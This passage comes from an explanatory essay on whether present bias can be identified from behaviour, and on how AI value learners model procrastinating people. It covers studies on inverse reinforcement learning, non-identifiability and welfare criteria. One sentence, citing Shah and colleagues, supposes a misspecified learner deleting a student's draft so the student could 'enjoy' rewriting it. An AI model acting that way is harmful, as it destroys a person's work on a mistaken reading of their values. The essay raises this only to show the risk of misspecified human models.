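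Knowing the mean and variance of the costs doesn't necessarily help. If the learner doesn't know the size of the penalty, a consistent person with δ = 1 can still produce any such record, whatever the mean and variance are, because adding the same amount to every cost and to the penalty, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change this person's choices.

### Two people with a parking fine

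Heidhues and Strack also give an example with realistically distributed costs. Two people have 30 days to pay a parking fine, and lose 5 if they don't. One is time-consistent and the other is sophisticated with β = 0.8. Their costs follow log-normal distributions with slightly different parameters. Their chances of paying differ by less than half a percentage point on every day, and if they haven't paid by the last day, each has about a 73% chance of paying then. To detect the difference, a learner would need to observe more parking fines than most people get.

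In their other example, a consistent person has five days to do a task. The analyst knows the exact chance of completion on each day, the mean and standard deviation of the payoffs, and that δ is 1. The analyst has to guess only the shape of the payoff distribution, which is in fact uniform.

| Assumed shape | Estimated β (true value 1) |
| --- | --- |
| Uniform (correct) | 1.00 |
| Normal | 0.82 |
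| Logistic | 0.76 |
| Laplace | 0.63 to 0.64 |
| Extreme value | 0.56 to 0.57 |

Four common assumptions make a person with no present bias appear to have a moderate or strong one. The error is hard to detect from the fit, as it was for Gabaix and Laibson's misled analyst, because the normal distribution predicts the record almost perfectly. More days of data don't reliably help either. In a version where the person was naive with a true β of 0.9, the estimates eventually moved further from the truth as days were added.

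Even with several deadlines, the times at which people complete a task may not reveal β. *A Note on the Identification of Present Bias and Forgetting from Task-Completion* (Heffetz, O'Donoghue and Schneider, 2023) simulates a task with deadlines on days 20, 40 and 60 and a penalty of 20 for missing each. Lowering β from 1 to 0.8 made the simulated people slower to finish, but also reducing the highest possible effort cost from about 1,490 to about 1,090 brought the daily completion rates almost back to the original ones. These are numerical examples, not a proof, but they assume a simple shape for the costs, which should have made β easier to find.

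In Heidhues and Strack's model, even a sophisticated person with present bias never wants an earlier deadline, because a later one gives them more chances of a day when the task is easy. Offering an earlier deadline therefore wouldn't expose the bias, and a learner would be wrong to take their refusal as a sign of consistency.

### Paying to be rid of the task

The learner could also ask the person at the end of each evening how much they would pay to have someone else take over the task. Someone waiting for an easier evening has fewer chances of getting one as the deadline approaches, so the amount they would pay should rise quickly. If they are putting the task off because of present bias, the amount should rise more slowly.

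A few such prices are not enough. In the report example, the consistent person would pay 5.5 after the first evening and 10 after the last. Now take a sophisticated person with β = 0.6, for whom an easy evening costs 5.25, a hard one 9.5 and a very hard one 12, and for whom missing the deadline costs 16.7. This person would write equally often and pay the same amounts:

- After the last evening: 0.6 × 16.7 = 10
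- After the first evening: 0.6 × (½ × 5.25 + ¼ × 9.5 + ¼ × 16.7) = 5.5

If the learner knew how bad the penalty was for the person, the last payment would be enough to identify present bias. Otherwise, the learner needs prices from many more days.

Heidhues and Strack calculated how many days of prices a learner would need for the consistent person with uniform payoffs. With 5 days of exact prices, any β between 0.82 and 1.28 fits, even if the learner knows that δ is 1. (A β above 1 means giving extra weight to the future.) With 20 days, the range is very narrow if the learner knows δ, but a learner that doesn't know δ still can't rule out a β of 0.84. These calculations assume that the person is sophisticated and states every price exactly, so a learner with real answers would need more days.

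### When a changed plan is consistent

Completion dates don't show what the person planned to do. A broken plan looks like much better evidence of present bias, although the person may have learned something after making it. Strack and Taubinsky (2026), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, ask when a change of plan can't be a sensible response to new information.

One of their examples comes from an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen. About 50% of people picked a healthy snack when choosing a week in advance, but only about 20% did when they could choose again on the day. Time-consistent people could produce the same figures. Suppose that on one day in five a person feels overfull and prefers the healthy snack by 5 units, while on other days they prefer the unhealthy one by 1. If they don't know in advance which kind of day it will be, they should choose the healthy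 snack, because 0.2 × 5 is more than 0.8 × 1.

Now suppose that 38% of people don't know what kind of day it will be, and the other 62% do. In advance, all of the first group and a fifth of the second choose the healthy snack, which makes 50%. On the day, only the 20% who feel overfull want it. About 30% of people change their minds, all of them towards the unhealthy snack. (Strack and Taubinsky give this figure as 38%, but a fifth of the people who didn't know keep to the healthy snack.)

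The general result covers choices between two options, and choices along a scale, such as how many tasks to do tonight, if people like an amount less the further it is from their favourite. If the learner knows the person's full advance ranking, choices refute time consistency only when the person prefers one option to another in advance but never prefers it on the day.

Someone who always plans to write and then watches a film on 99 evenings out of 100 could therefore be consistent, if writing matters enormously on the remaining evening and they can't tell in advance which one it will be. The choices can't rule this out, though it may be hard to believe, because they show only which option the person prefers, not by how much. Strack and Taubinsky know of no study of revised plans that found such a complete reversal.

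The same problem affects estimates of β from work. Suppose someone plans to split a task equally between two weeks, but when the first week comes, they do an average of 45% of it then, which is close to what Augenblick and colleagues found. If the burden of work rises with the square of the amount, the estimate of β depends on what the person learned after making the plan.

| What the person learns after planning | Estimated β |
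| --- | --- |
| How hard both weeks are | 0.82 |
| How hard the second week is | 0.93 |
| How hard the first week is | 0.72 |
| How hard the first week is, which predicts a larger change in the second | 1.53 |
| How hard the first week is, which predicts a smaller change in the second | 0.56 |

In these models, a few weeks are very hard, so most weeks turn out easier than the average. News about the second week is therefore usually good, which gives the person a reason to move work there. Present bias then explains less of the shift, so the estimate of β is closer to 1. News about the first week usually gives the person a reason to do more work now, so explaining why they do less requires a stronger bias.

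Economists usually make the assumption in the first row. Strack and Taubinsky find that, without it, Augenblick and colleagues' data fit any β between 0.66 and 1.12, even after leaving out the most extreme fifth of the individual estimates. They also estimate that lasting differences in people's time preferences explain at most 2% of the variation in how students revised their choices. Adding the data on who accepted commitment hardly narrows the range of β. This makes the 9% drop in work weaker evidence of a motive than it first appears.

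Such revisions are still some evidence of present bias. In most studies, people revise their plans towards whatever is more immediately gratifying, and Strack and Taubinsky think this is unlikely to be a coincidence. News alone could explain the pattern only if people had rare but strong reasons to prefer the less gratifying option in study after study.

News might also help explain why people show less present bias over money than over work. An evening's work can turn out much harder than expected, but $20 is usually worth about as much on Friday as it seemed on Monday.

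### Putting a price on the options

Strack and Taubinsky show that a learner can do much better by asking how much the person prefers one option to the other. In the snack example, suppose the person would give up $5 to have the healthy snack on the 20% of days when they feel overfull, and $1 to have the unhealthy one on any other day. On average, they value the healthy snack at 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = $0.20 more than the unhealthy one. A consistent person who knows how often they feel overfull would pay $0.20 for it in advance. Someone who knows this but would pay $1 is inconsistent. News can change what a person would pay on a particular day, but a consistent person with correct expectations would still pay the average in advance.

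Prices can also show how strong the bias is. Augenblick and Rabin asked people how much work they would do for money they would receive later. Suppose someone wants $8 for an hour's extra work when agreeing to it in advance, but an average of $10 when they have to do it at once. In advance, β reduces the weight of both the work and the pay, so it cancels out, but on the day it reduces only the value of the pay, so β is 8/10 = 0.8. This calculation uses the average price and needs no assumption about how the burden of work varies from day to day.

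It does assume that the news that changes how the person feels about the work doesn't change how much they value the payment. This assumption is more plausible if the sums are small and the payment comes well after both choices. It is less plausible for someone with an unstable income, because an unexpected bill could make them want the money more.

A difference in prices also doesn't show which reading is right. Strack and Taubinsky's test checks whether someone is consistent and has correct expectations, so it could be failed by a person who is too optimistic about their free time or one for whom resisting temptation takes effort.

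### Things that matter only later

Even if a learner cannot ask for prices, it can sometimes find situations that differ only in their consequences. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025) take this approach in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. They first show that if payoffs can differ freely between situations, some reward function fits the choices exactly for every β and δ. They then add exclusion restrictions, which are assumptions that some known feature affects future payoffs but not the current one.

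Suppose finishing the report tonight lets the person go to a concert tomorrow. There is a concert only in some weeks, but the evenings are otherwise the same. The learner knows from other choices that the concert is worth 10 to this person. If the concert makes finishing the report tonight more attractive by 7, the person gives tomorrow a weight of 0.7.

This weight is the product of β and δ, so the person might have β = 0.7 and δ = 1, or β = 1 and δ = 0.7. To tell these two cases apart, the learner needs a concert that is two days away. If that concert also makes writing more attractive by 7, δ is 1 and the person is present-biased. If the increase is only 4.9, each day of delay reduces the weight by the same proportion, and the person is an exponential discounter.

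Abbring and colleagues use margarine as an example. The price of a rival brand doesn't change how much someone enjoys the brand they buy today, but it helps predict later prices. People also tend to stick with the brand they bought last, so a buyer who thinks ahead may avoid getting used to one brand while a rival is cheap and likely to stay cheap. The rival's price wouldn't affect how a buyer who cares only about today chooses between that brand and some other spread.

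With two such restrictions, only a limited number of pairs of β and δ fit the data, apart from some special cases. In a simple three-period model, only one pair fits. But the general bound can be high, as with the margarine data, where 120 combinations of prices and brand loyalty give a bound of 120², or 14,400 pairs. Those data also allow about 3,400 comparisons instead of two, which should rule out most of these pairs.

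Precision is a bigger problem. Abbring and colleagues simulated the choices of a million people with β = 0.8 and δ = 0.5, and repeated this 100 times. They estimated the product βδ, 0.4, fairly well, but the separate estimates of β and δ varied widely, with low values of one accompanying high values of the other. When they fitted an exponential model instead, they got a δ of 0.40. A learner with such data would know roughly how much people care about the next period, but not whether they are present-biased or simply impatient.

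The method also assumes that people are sophisticated and that the learner knows the distribution of the random part of their payoffs. Heidhues and Strack's five-day example shows how much can go wrong when the learner guesses that distribution. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2025) show in *Revisiting the Non-Parametric Analysis of Time-Inconsistent Preferences* that a test that avoids such guesses, which checks whether someone's purchases fit sophisticated quasi-hyperbolic discounting, is too lax.

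### Which data to collect

If a learner wants to measure someone's present bias, the following data are worth collecting, with the most useful first.

1. **Prices in advance and on the day.** The learner asks what payment the person would want for an evening's work, both a week ahead and that evening, with the money always arriving much later. It repeats this over many evenings and compares the averages.
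2. **What changed after the plan.** The learner asks whether the person was ill, had a visitor or heard from the client. A broken plan is much stronger evidence of inconsistency if nothing relevant has changed.
3. **Responses to effort and to later payments.** Heffetz and colleagues suggest looking for cases in which these vary separately, because a present-biased person should react more strongly to effort now than to money later. Such cases are hard to find, but a learner could create them by drafting part of the report on randomly chosen evenings.
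4. **Responses to reminders.** Someone who forgets about a task can look just like someone who puts it off. Heffetz and colleagues point to parking tickets in New York, where the timing of reminder letters changed. A letter should make a difference only to people who had forgotten.
5. **Predictions.** A small reward for correctly predicting their own choices can show whether the person is naive, though it doesn't measure β.
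6. **Prices for being rid of a task.** These need about 20 days of accurate answers, as well as a good estimate of δ from elsewhere.
7. **Situations that differ only in their later consequences.** The learner can often find these in existing records, but they mostly reveal the product of β and δ.
8. **Commitment.** People accept and refuse it for too many reasons besides present bias.
9. **More completion dates.** These help to predict when the person will finish the next report, but they say almost nothing about β unless the learner already knows how the costs vary.

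## How value learners model time-inconsistent people

Since a record of behaviour doesn't determine β, a value learner has to start with assumptions about how people choose. Researchers usually write these assumptions as a program that simulates a person. Given a set of values and biases, the program produces a probability for each action, and the learner inverts it to infer the values and biases from observed actions.

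### Donuts on the way to the café

Evans and colleagues, who gave the example of the smoker who wishes to quit, built a program of this kind that much later work refers to. Its simulated person chooses each action with a probability proportional to

exp(α × expected utility)

This is the softmax rule. If α is 0, the person chooses at random, and the larger α is, the more reliably they pick the best action. With α = 1 and two actions whose expected utilities differ by 1, they pick the better one about 73% of the time. The expected utility includes later rewards, and a reward d steps away gets the usual hyperbolic weight of 1/(1 + kd).

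The simulated person can be naive or sophisticated. A naive person expects to keep using today's weights later, while a sophisticated person foresees that they will count steps from zero again.

Evans and colleagues have this person walk around a grid looking for lunch. The shortest route to a vegetarian café runs past a donut shop. Another branch of the donut shop is slightly nearer to the start, and a longer route to the café avoids the temptation. Suppose k is 1, donuts are worth 10 and the café is worth 25. The nearer donut shop is 3 steps from the start, the one on the short route is 4, and the café is 6 by the short route and 8 by the long one.

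| Where the person decides | Donuts | Café |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 10/4 = 2.5 at the nearer shop | 25/7 = 3.6 by the short route, 25/9 = 2.8 by the long one |
| At the door of the shop on the route | 10 | 25/3 = 8.3 |

Alice, who is naive, sets off for the café by the short route and ends up eating donuts. Beth, who is sophisticated, knows she would end up at the donut shop if she took the short route, so she takes the long one.

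If Alice had wanted donuts all along, she would have gone to the nearer shop, and if she had consistently wanted the café, she would have reached it. Leaving noise aside, a learner can infer from her walk that the café is worth between 17.5 and 30 to her. Below 17.5, she wouldn't have set out for it, and above 30, she would have resisted the donuts. Beth's detour implies a value between 22.5 and 30, because above 30 she could have trusted herself on the short route.

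A real learner isn't given k or α, whether the person is naive, or what the person believes about the shops. Evans and colleagues therefore infer all of these together. They start with a prior in which every value within some range is equally likely, and multiply the prior probability of each combination by the probability that such a person would have taken the observed walk. The result is a set of possible explanations, weighted by probability. For example, if there is a closed noodle shop on Beth's route, she may have been avoiding donuts, or she may have wanted noodles without knowing the shop was closed.

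In the most striking case, the same person has lunch three times, twice at the donut shop and once at the café after Beth's detour. The learner assigns a probability of 0.59 to this person preferring the café. A learner that allowed only for random slips would infer that they prefer donuts and treat the detour as a slip. The detour is strong evidence for the café because few people who simply liked donuts would take it. But 0.59 is not far from even odds, and it rises if the prior gives less probability to very noisy behaviour.

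### Do people draw the same conclusions?

Evans and colleagues checked the program against 120 human judges. They told the judges that the walker knew all about the restaurants, showed them two earlier trips to the café, and asked them to rate several explanations of Alice's or Beth's walk. The explanations the judges rated highest were that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it.

Other judges, 31 for Alice and 40 for Beth, saw no earlier trips and wrote their own explanations. The judges and the program agreed on the three most likely kinds of explanation, and both ranked time inconsistency below false beliefs and simple preferences. This ranking is sensible because temptation explains Alice's walk only if the café's value falls within a narrow range.

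In a third experiment, 50 judges saw the three lunches, and 54% of them thought the walker preferred the café. That is close to both the program's 59% and the 50% expected from guessing. Evans and colleagues give a 95% margin of error of 7 percentage points, but if each judge gave one answer, 7 points is the standard error and the 95% margin is about 14.

These experiments test whether the program interprets behaviour the way people do. They can't show that either interpretation is correct, because the walkers were simulated and had no real preferences. Evans and colleagues want later work to find a better standard than human judgement.

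Evans and colleagues built hyperbolic discounting into this program as a bias. They define Alice's preferences as her utilities before any weighting. As with β, the same formula would also fit someone who really does prefer donuts once at the door, and the learner could not determine which description is right from any number of lunches.

### The gym membership

Skalse and Abate show that a learner that knows exactly how a person discounts, and can watch them forever, may still be unable to tell what would be good for that person. In their main example, someone can buy a gym membership (a reward of −1), then exercise (−16) and then enjoy the benefits (30), or go home at any point before exercising (0). The person weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + t).

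| Plan | Value at the start | Value once at the gym |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Go home without buying | 0 | – |
| Buy, then go home | −1 | 0 |
| Buy, exercise, enjoy the benefits | −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 | −16 + 30/2 = −1 |

Three kinds of people with these values behave differently.

- A naive person buys the membership and then goes home.
- A sophisticated person foresees this and doesn't buy it.
- A resolute person makes the best plan by the weights they have at the start and sticks to it, so they buy the membership and exercise.

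Skalse and Abate add softmax noise to all three. The noise helps the learner, because how often the person makes each choice shows how much better one option seems than another. For a naive person, the learner can infer that buying seems 1 unit better than going home and that exercising later seems 1 unit worse. But other values produce the same two differences.

| | Original values | Rival values |
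| --- | --- | --- |
| Buying the membership | −1 | 1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Enjoying the benefits | 30 | 0 |
| Apparent advantage of buying, at the start | 1 | 1 |
| Apparent advantage of exercising, at the gym | −1 | −1 |
| True gain from exercising, without discounting | 14 | −1 |

The person with the rival values likes signing up, mildly dislikes exercise and gets nothing from it. They behave exactly like the original person, including how often they slip. A learner designed to help without discounting the future should get the original person to exercise and leave the other alone, but it can't distinguish them by their behavior.

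Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is almost universal in environments that end after a limited number of steps. It arises whenever the person's actions affect which situation they face next and the person weights the next step, relative to the current one, differently from the agent whose behaviour the learner wants to compute. For every reward function, there is then another that fits unlimited data equally well but would lead that agent to behave differently. If the person and the agent give the next step the same relative weight but weight later steps differently, Skalse and Abate prove only that the problem arises in at least one such environment.

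A learner that wanted to plan with δ = 1 would have the same trouble with an exponential discounter with δ = 0.5, so the problem doesn't depend on hyperbolic discounting. The learner could avoid it by planning with the person's own discounting, but then it would sign the naive person up for the gym and send them home when it was time to exercise.

The theorem doesn't show that the rival sets of values are plausible. Few people enjoy paying for a gym, and a learner told that buying costs the person exactly 1 could rule out every set but the original. But if its estimate of the apparent advantage of buying were off by 0.1, its estimate of the benefits would be off by 1.2. Abbring and colleagues' own method is similarly imprecise. They say this is because knowing which features matter only later doesn't capture preference reversals well.

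*Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (Tsubota, 2021) shows that, in a model with a final date, changes in a sophisticated person's choices over time can identify β, δ and the person's utilities together. A learner that used this approach would have to rule out changes in the utilities themselves.

### Would a second gym help?

Suppose the same naive person also visits a second gym, where the benefits take one step longer to arrive. With the original values, exercising there seems worse than going home by 16 − 30/3 = 6, so at α = 1 they would exercise only 0.2% of the time, compared with 27% at the first gym. With the rival values, they would exercise 27% of the time at both gyms, so a value learner could infer which values they have from how often they exercise at the second.

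It even partly reveals k. If the learner didn't know k but observed how often the person bought a membership and exercised at each gym, two possibilities would remain: k = 1 with the original values, or k = 3 with −2.5 for buying, −12.7 for exercising and 46.7 for the benefits. Exercise is worthwhile in both cases.

Researchers have proved more general results of this kind for exponential discounters. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that observing behaviour under two suitably different environments or discount rates is typically enough to identify the reward function, except for a constant that makes no difference. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a simple test for whether a particular set of environments is enough. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*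 (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that a learner that can design the environments itself needs only a small number of experiments.

So observing a person in more environments helps, but only if they want the same things and plan in the same way in each. That is a strong assumption. The Berkeley students' present bias over money was almost unrelated to their present bias over work, so a value learner would need a different model of their behaviour for each.

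### Three accounts of one procrastinator

The gym example assumes that the learner knows how the person turns values into actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider a learner that must infer this too. They suppose that the learner can already predict everything the person will do, and only has to separate the behaviour into a reward function and a model of how the person acts on it.

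Any reward function will then fit the observed behaviour, because some behavioural model produces that behaviour from it. This is true, for example, of someone who watches films every evening and writes the report on the last night.

| What the person values | How they act | What a helpful learner would do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spending each evening exactly as they do | They always choose the best action | Change nothing |
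| Nothing | They act this way whatever they value | Anything, since nothing matters |
| Avoiding exactly what they do | They always choose the worst action | Stop them every evening |

Each of these accounts predicts every evening perfectly. Economists are familiar with the first. Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of methods from economics and machine learning, that one can always fit behaviour by setting the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of its probability.

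Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest account that fits the person's behaviour does not rule out any of these accounts. They measure the simplicity of a description by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any account that reproduces the behaviour must contain about as much information as the behaviour itself. The three accounts in the table add almost nothing to that, so they are about as simple as such an account can be.

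On a sensible account, the person values both the finished report and pleasant evenings, but gives too much weight to tonight. The account must also specify how strong the bias is, when it applies and what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that specifying all this takes a lot of extra information, because people's judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, between individuals and even with the order of the questions. They present this part of their argument as a conjecture.

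A real learner sees only some evenings and has to predict the rest. The sensible account might do this better than a list of past behaviour, which would be a reason to prefer it. But reversing every preference and bias in it gives an account that is almost exactly as simple, in which the person hates finished reports and pleasant evenings. The reversed account predicts the same behaviour as the sensible one in every possible situation, so no further observation can rule it out.

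Asking the person doesn't avoid the problem, because their answer is also behaviour. "I wish I had started earlier" is evidence of what they value only if people tend to mean what they say. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative, and conclude that a learner can't do without them. They also note that people often agree about one another's motives and mistakes, so people must already share many such assumptions. Evans and colleagues make a strong normative assumption by using a softmax rule, which makes better actions more likely. This excludes the possibility that the person has the opposite preferences and systematically chooses what they value least.

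### When a bias helps the learner

If the learner's behavioural model is right, a person's biases can make their values easier to infer. For instance, if a person with a β of 0.7 keeps planning to write the report and then doesn't, the learner can infer that its value to them is between 10 and about 14.3. Someone without present bias would write it, and the learner could infer only that its value is greater than the effort of 10.

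In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied how general this effect is. They simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including hyperbolic discounting, short planning horizons, optimism and random noise, in small artificial worlds with 64 possible sets of values. The learner knew each person's bias exactly. Given enough data, it learned more about a person's values from seven of the eight kinds, at some strength of the bias, than from perfectly rational behaviour.

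They found the same in a driving simulation with four possible sets of values. A driver who planned 7 steps ahead merged between two cars whatever their values were, so watching the driver gave the learner less than 1% of the information it needed to tell the four apart. A driver who planned only 3 steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed and merged otherwise, which gave the learner 50% of the information.

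This evidence has a gap on procrastination. The simulated hyperbolic discounters calculate the value of each situation from what they will really do next, so they always predict their own choices correctly. The simulations therefore don't show how much a learner can gain from watching a naive person, although the report example suggests it could be a lot.

### The cost of a wrong model

Chan and colleagues also gave the learner the usual model, which allows only for random slips, and had it observe the biased people's behaviour. It often did worse than if it had ignored that behaviour and kept its original guess. In one case, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward because they can't see as far as a larger one, and the learner infers that the small reward is nearly as good.

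The learner could avoid this without a perfect model. In many cases it did much better than with the usual model when it was given the kind of bias but not its strength. It also did better when it modelled one form of short-sightedness as another, for example a low discount factor as a short planning horizon.

But both forms of short-sightedness push behaviour in the same direction, and confusing a bias with a false belief can be much worse than confusing the two. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline after several late nights. A learner that assumed hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that the student could enjoy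 writing it again.

A learner can also be wrong about which options the person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) shows that in the worst case this error leads the learner to infer the opposite of the person's true values. If someone couldn't write a report because they had visitors all evening, a learner whose model leaves out the visitors will treat the unwritten report as evidence that the person didn't want to write it.

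In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove two results about how errors in a learner's model of a person affect the values it infers. The first is that when actions vary continuously, a tiny error in the model can produce a very large error in the inferred values. The proof uses a person whose behaviour differs from the model at exactly the actions the learner happens to observe, which is unlikely in practice. The second is that, under one further condition, the average squared error in the inferred values is at most a constant times the average error in the model, so improving the model would steadily lower this limit.

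Roughly, the condition is that as something becomes more valuable to the person, an action that has become less likely can't become more likely again. Hong and colleagues think many natural biases satisfy it, and found only small errors in simulations and in data from people playing a spacecraft-landing game.

But sophisticated people can violate it. As the café's value to Beth rises from 20 to 27, she becomes less likely to take the short route, because the detour looks better. Once the value passes 30, she can resist the donuts, and the short route becomes her best choice. The reassuring result therefore may not cover people who manage their own temptations.

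### Learning the bias from data

Since a wrong assumption can cause such large errors, it would be better to learn the behavioural model from data. Shah and colleagues tried this by training a neural network to learn how simulated people, including naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, turned values into actions. They still needed assumptions because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result. In one version, they gave the learner the people's values for some tasks, and in the other, they assumed that the people were close to rational.

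In Shah and colleagues' experiments, learning the bias could work better than assuming the wrong one, but the neural network planned less accurately than an exact calculation, and this loss of accuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. They concluded that learners would need to combine data with what researchers already know about human biases.

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) starts from a theory of attention in which people picture only the details that seem worth the effort. The learner is given what a driver values and infers what the driver tends to overlook, such as ice on the road. In tests on 1,000 simulated drivers, it estimated a tendency to ignore traffic cones well. It was less accurate for parked cars, because hitting one is so bad that even a driver who tends to ignore them usually pays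 attention. If the same holds for procrastination, a learner would estimate someone's inattention best from tasks that matter little to them.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, inferred people's values and foresight together. They assumed that a person's values stay the same across situations but how far ahead they look varies. The data came from 52 people guiding a pedestrian across a simulated road and 47 driving on a simulated highway.

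| | Crossing the road | Highway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actions predicted correctly, standard method | 55% | 63% |
| Actions predicted correctly, with varying foresight | 65% | 72% |
| Actions predicted correctly, by imitation without inferring values | 69% | 79% |
| Correlation between the values the first two methods inferred | 0.75 | 0.86 |

Allowing for limited foresight clearly improved the predictions, although imitation, which infers no values, predicted best. It is less clear whether the inferred values improved. They were about as similar between the two methods (0.80) as between repeated runs of the new one (0.87), so the better behavioural model seems to have changed them little.

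Kim and colleagues also compared the inferred foresight with a questionnaire on impulsivity. On the highway, the more impulsive drivers were, the more a car in front changed how far ahead they looked, with a correlation of 0.42 after controlling for their scores. But the estimates of this change were inconsistent between runs of the method. Foresight on the highway also ranged only from about 2 to 5 seconds, a much shorter timescale than putting off a report for weeks.

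A value learner can also leave the bias unexplained and trust some choices less. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) does this for the human judgements that companies use to train AI models. It adjusts the equivalent of α for each response, so that the learner draws weaker conclusions from judgements that a bias has probably affected. A learner could do the same with last-minute choices to watch a film. This is safer than taking those choices at face value, but it discards the evidence that a broken plan can provide about the value of the report.

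Most of these methods also assume that a person's way of choosing is fixed, an assumption that Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out in earlier work on human biases. But in the experiment with two weeks of evening tasks, a single neutral reminder changed how students planned. A learner that sends such reminders changes the behaviour it is trying to model, so it would have to treat the evenings before and after a reminder as evidence about the same values but different beliefs.

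## Whose ranking counts: present self, long-run self or informed self

A value learner could have a perfect model of how someone procrastinates and still not know which of that person's rankings to act on. Suppose a person can write a report on Tuesday evening or not at all. Writing it takes 8 units of effort that evening and brings a benefit of 10 the next day. Their β is 0.7 and their δ is 1.

| Day | Value of writing on Tuesday, compared with not writing |
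| --- | --- |
| Monday | 0.7 × (10 − 8) = 1.4 |
| Tuesday | 0.7 × 10 − 8 = −1 |
| Wednesday | 10, because the effort is over |

On Monday the person wants to write, on Tuesday they don't, and on Wednesday they wish they had, even if they count Tuesday's effort in full (10 − 8 = 2). Economists and philosophers have proposed several conflicting standards for what is best for such a person.

| Standard | What is best on Tuesday |
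| --- | --- |
| The choice at the moment of action | Not writing |
| The long-run criterion, with β = 1 | Writing, which is worth 10 − 8 = 2 |
| Only what all the selves agree on | No answer |
| The choice with full information and enough thought | Writing, if information raises the weight on tomorrow above 0.8 |
| What the person endorses on reflection | Depends on how they want to live |

### Tuesday's choice

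Tuesday's self has to do the work, and may know best how tiring it is. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) includes the argument that the choice at the moment of action can be trusted because people fully appreciate a reward only when it is in front of them. From a distance, they may think about it too abstractly.

But the person has this ranking on only one day. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2005), in *Optimal taxes for sin goods*, describe present bias as a preference that people "disagree with at every other moment of their lives". If someone offers on Monday to lock the television for Tuesday evening, the person accepts, and that is as much a choice as watching the film on Tuesday. Anyone who respects choices at the moment of action therefore has to explain why Tuesday's choice counts for more than Monday's.

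### The long-run self

O'Donoghue and Rabin imagine an extra period before the first one, in which the person has nothing to decide and gives all later periods equal weight. They judge outcomes from that period, a long-run criterion that amounts to setting β to 1. They prefer it to requiring agreement among all the selves, because that requirement lets a single self block a conclusion that almost every other self accepts. In *Present Bias* (2015), they add that the two approaches often lead to the same conclusions, and predict that economists will come to see the long-run criterion as the best single one. They also ask economists to say which criterion they are using and to check whether their conclusions hold under a different one.

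Critics object that this takes the planner's side without an argument. *Commitment and Welfare* (Caliendo and Findley, 2014) collects several versions of this objection. Gul and Pesendorfer, for example, wrote that the approach leaves a policymaker guarding the interests of "nonexistent former selves".

This objection is to favouring the first self, which is not quite the same as setting β to 1. Monday's self and the long-run self agree about Tuesday's report, since 1.4 is 0.7 times 2. But if the person could also write the report on Monday, Monday's self would rather leave it until Tuesday, while the long-run self would be indifferent. No actual self of this person ever has a β of 1, so using the long-run criterion requires a further reason for favouring a ranking the person never holds.

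Caliendo and Findley defend the first self's plan by simulating someone who saves over a lifetime. In middle age, this person wants to save less from then on than they had planned. But if they could also change the past, they would have their younger selves save even more than the plan required. Every self therefore prefers the original plan to what the person actually did. If people discount the past in the same way as the future, keeping to the plan closes 23% to 100% of the gap between each self's actual and ideal outcomes. If they don't care about past consumption at all, the range is 6% to 100%.

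A similar argument applies if there is a report to write every evening. Each evening's self loses 1 by writing its own report, but values each later report at 1.4. The last self has no later reports to value, but it has just received the benefit of 10 from the previous evening's work. Every self therefore prefers writing every evening to never writing. A learner that judged each evening separately would miss this agreement.

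This favors the plan over constant postponement, but it doesn't show that the plan is best. The first self would prefer to write every evening except the first.

Another defence of the long-run criterion is that Tuesday's self is outnumbered, because the person favours writing on most dates. Bernheim and Rangel reply that the result depends on what we count, since people may face the choice much more often in the moment than in advance. A person can also judge best in an unusual situation. Asking the person on Monday which day should count doesn't settle it either, because their answer is another choice made in advance.

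Choices made in advance can also be affected by hunger that will be irrelevant when the food arrives. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses another finding from Read and van Leeuwen's work on snacks. People choosing a week ahead were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack when they chose in the late afternoon than when they chose after lunch, even if the snack would arrive at the same time.

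### What every self accepts

Under the Pareto criterion, a change is an improvement only if it makes at least one self better off and none worse off. Neither writing on Tuesday nor skipping it is an improvement over the other, because Tuesday's self prefers to skip it and Monday's and Wednesday's selves want the writing done.

Giving the person more evenings doesn't solve the problem. Suppose they could write the report on any evening this year, but are naive and put it off every time. Each evening's self prefers never writing the report to writing it that evening. The Pareto criterion therefore doesn't rank writing it on any particular evening above postponing it all year.

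The test can also be too permissive. Bernheim and Rangel point out that if selves don't care about the past, saving everything for the last day of one's life always passes, because any other plan would leave the last self with less. This is true even for someone with no present bias.

Bernheim and Rangel therefore compare choices instead of selves. In their ranking, one option is strictly better than another if the person never chooses the other when both are available, in any situation we consider relevant to welfare, including situations with different dates of choice. If the person would choose an option in one of these situations, the ranking never counts it as worse than another option available there. They prove that every other ranking with this property makes fewer comparisons.

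They derive an exact test for a sophisticated person with present bias. One option beats another if its value, multiplied by β for every period of delay, exceeds the other's value, multiplied by β only once if it is delayed. Both values are calculated from the first self's date. Suppose that date is Monday, and writing the report means missing a film worth 8.

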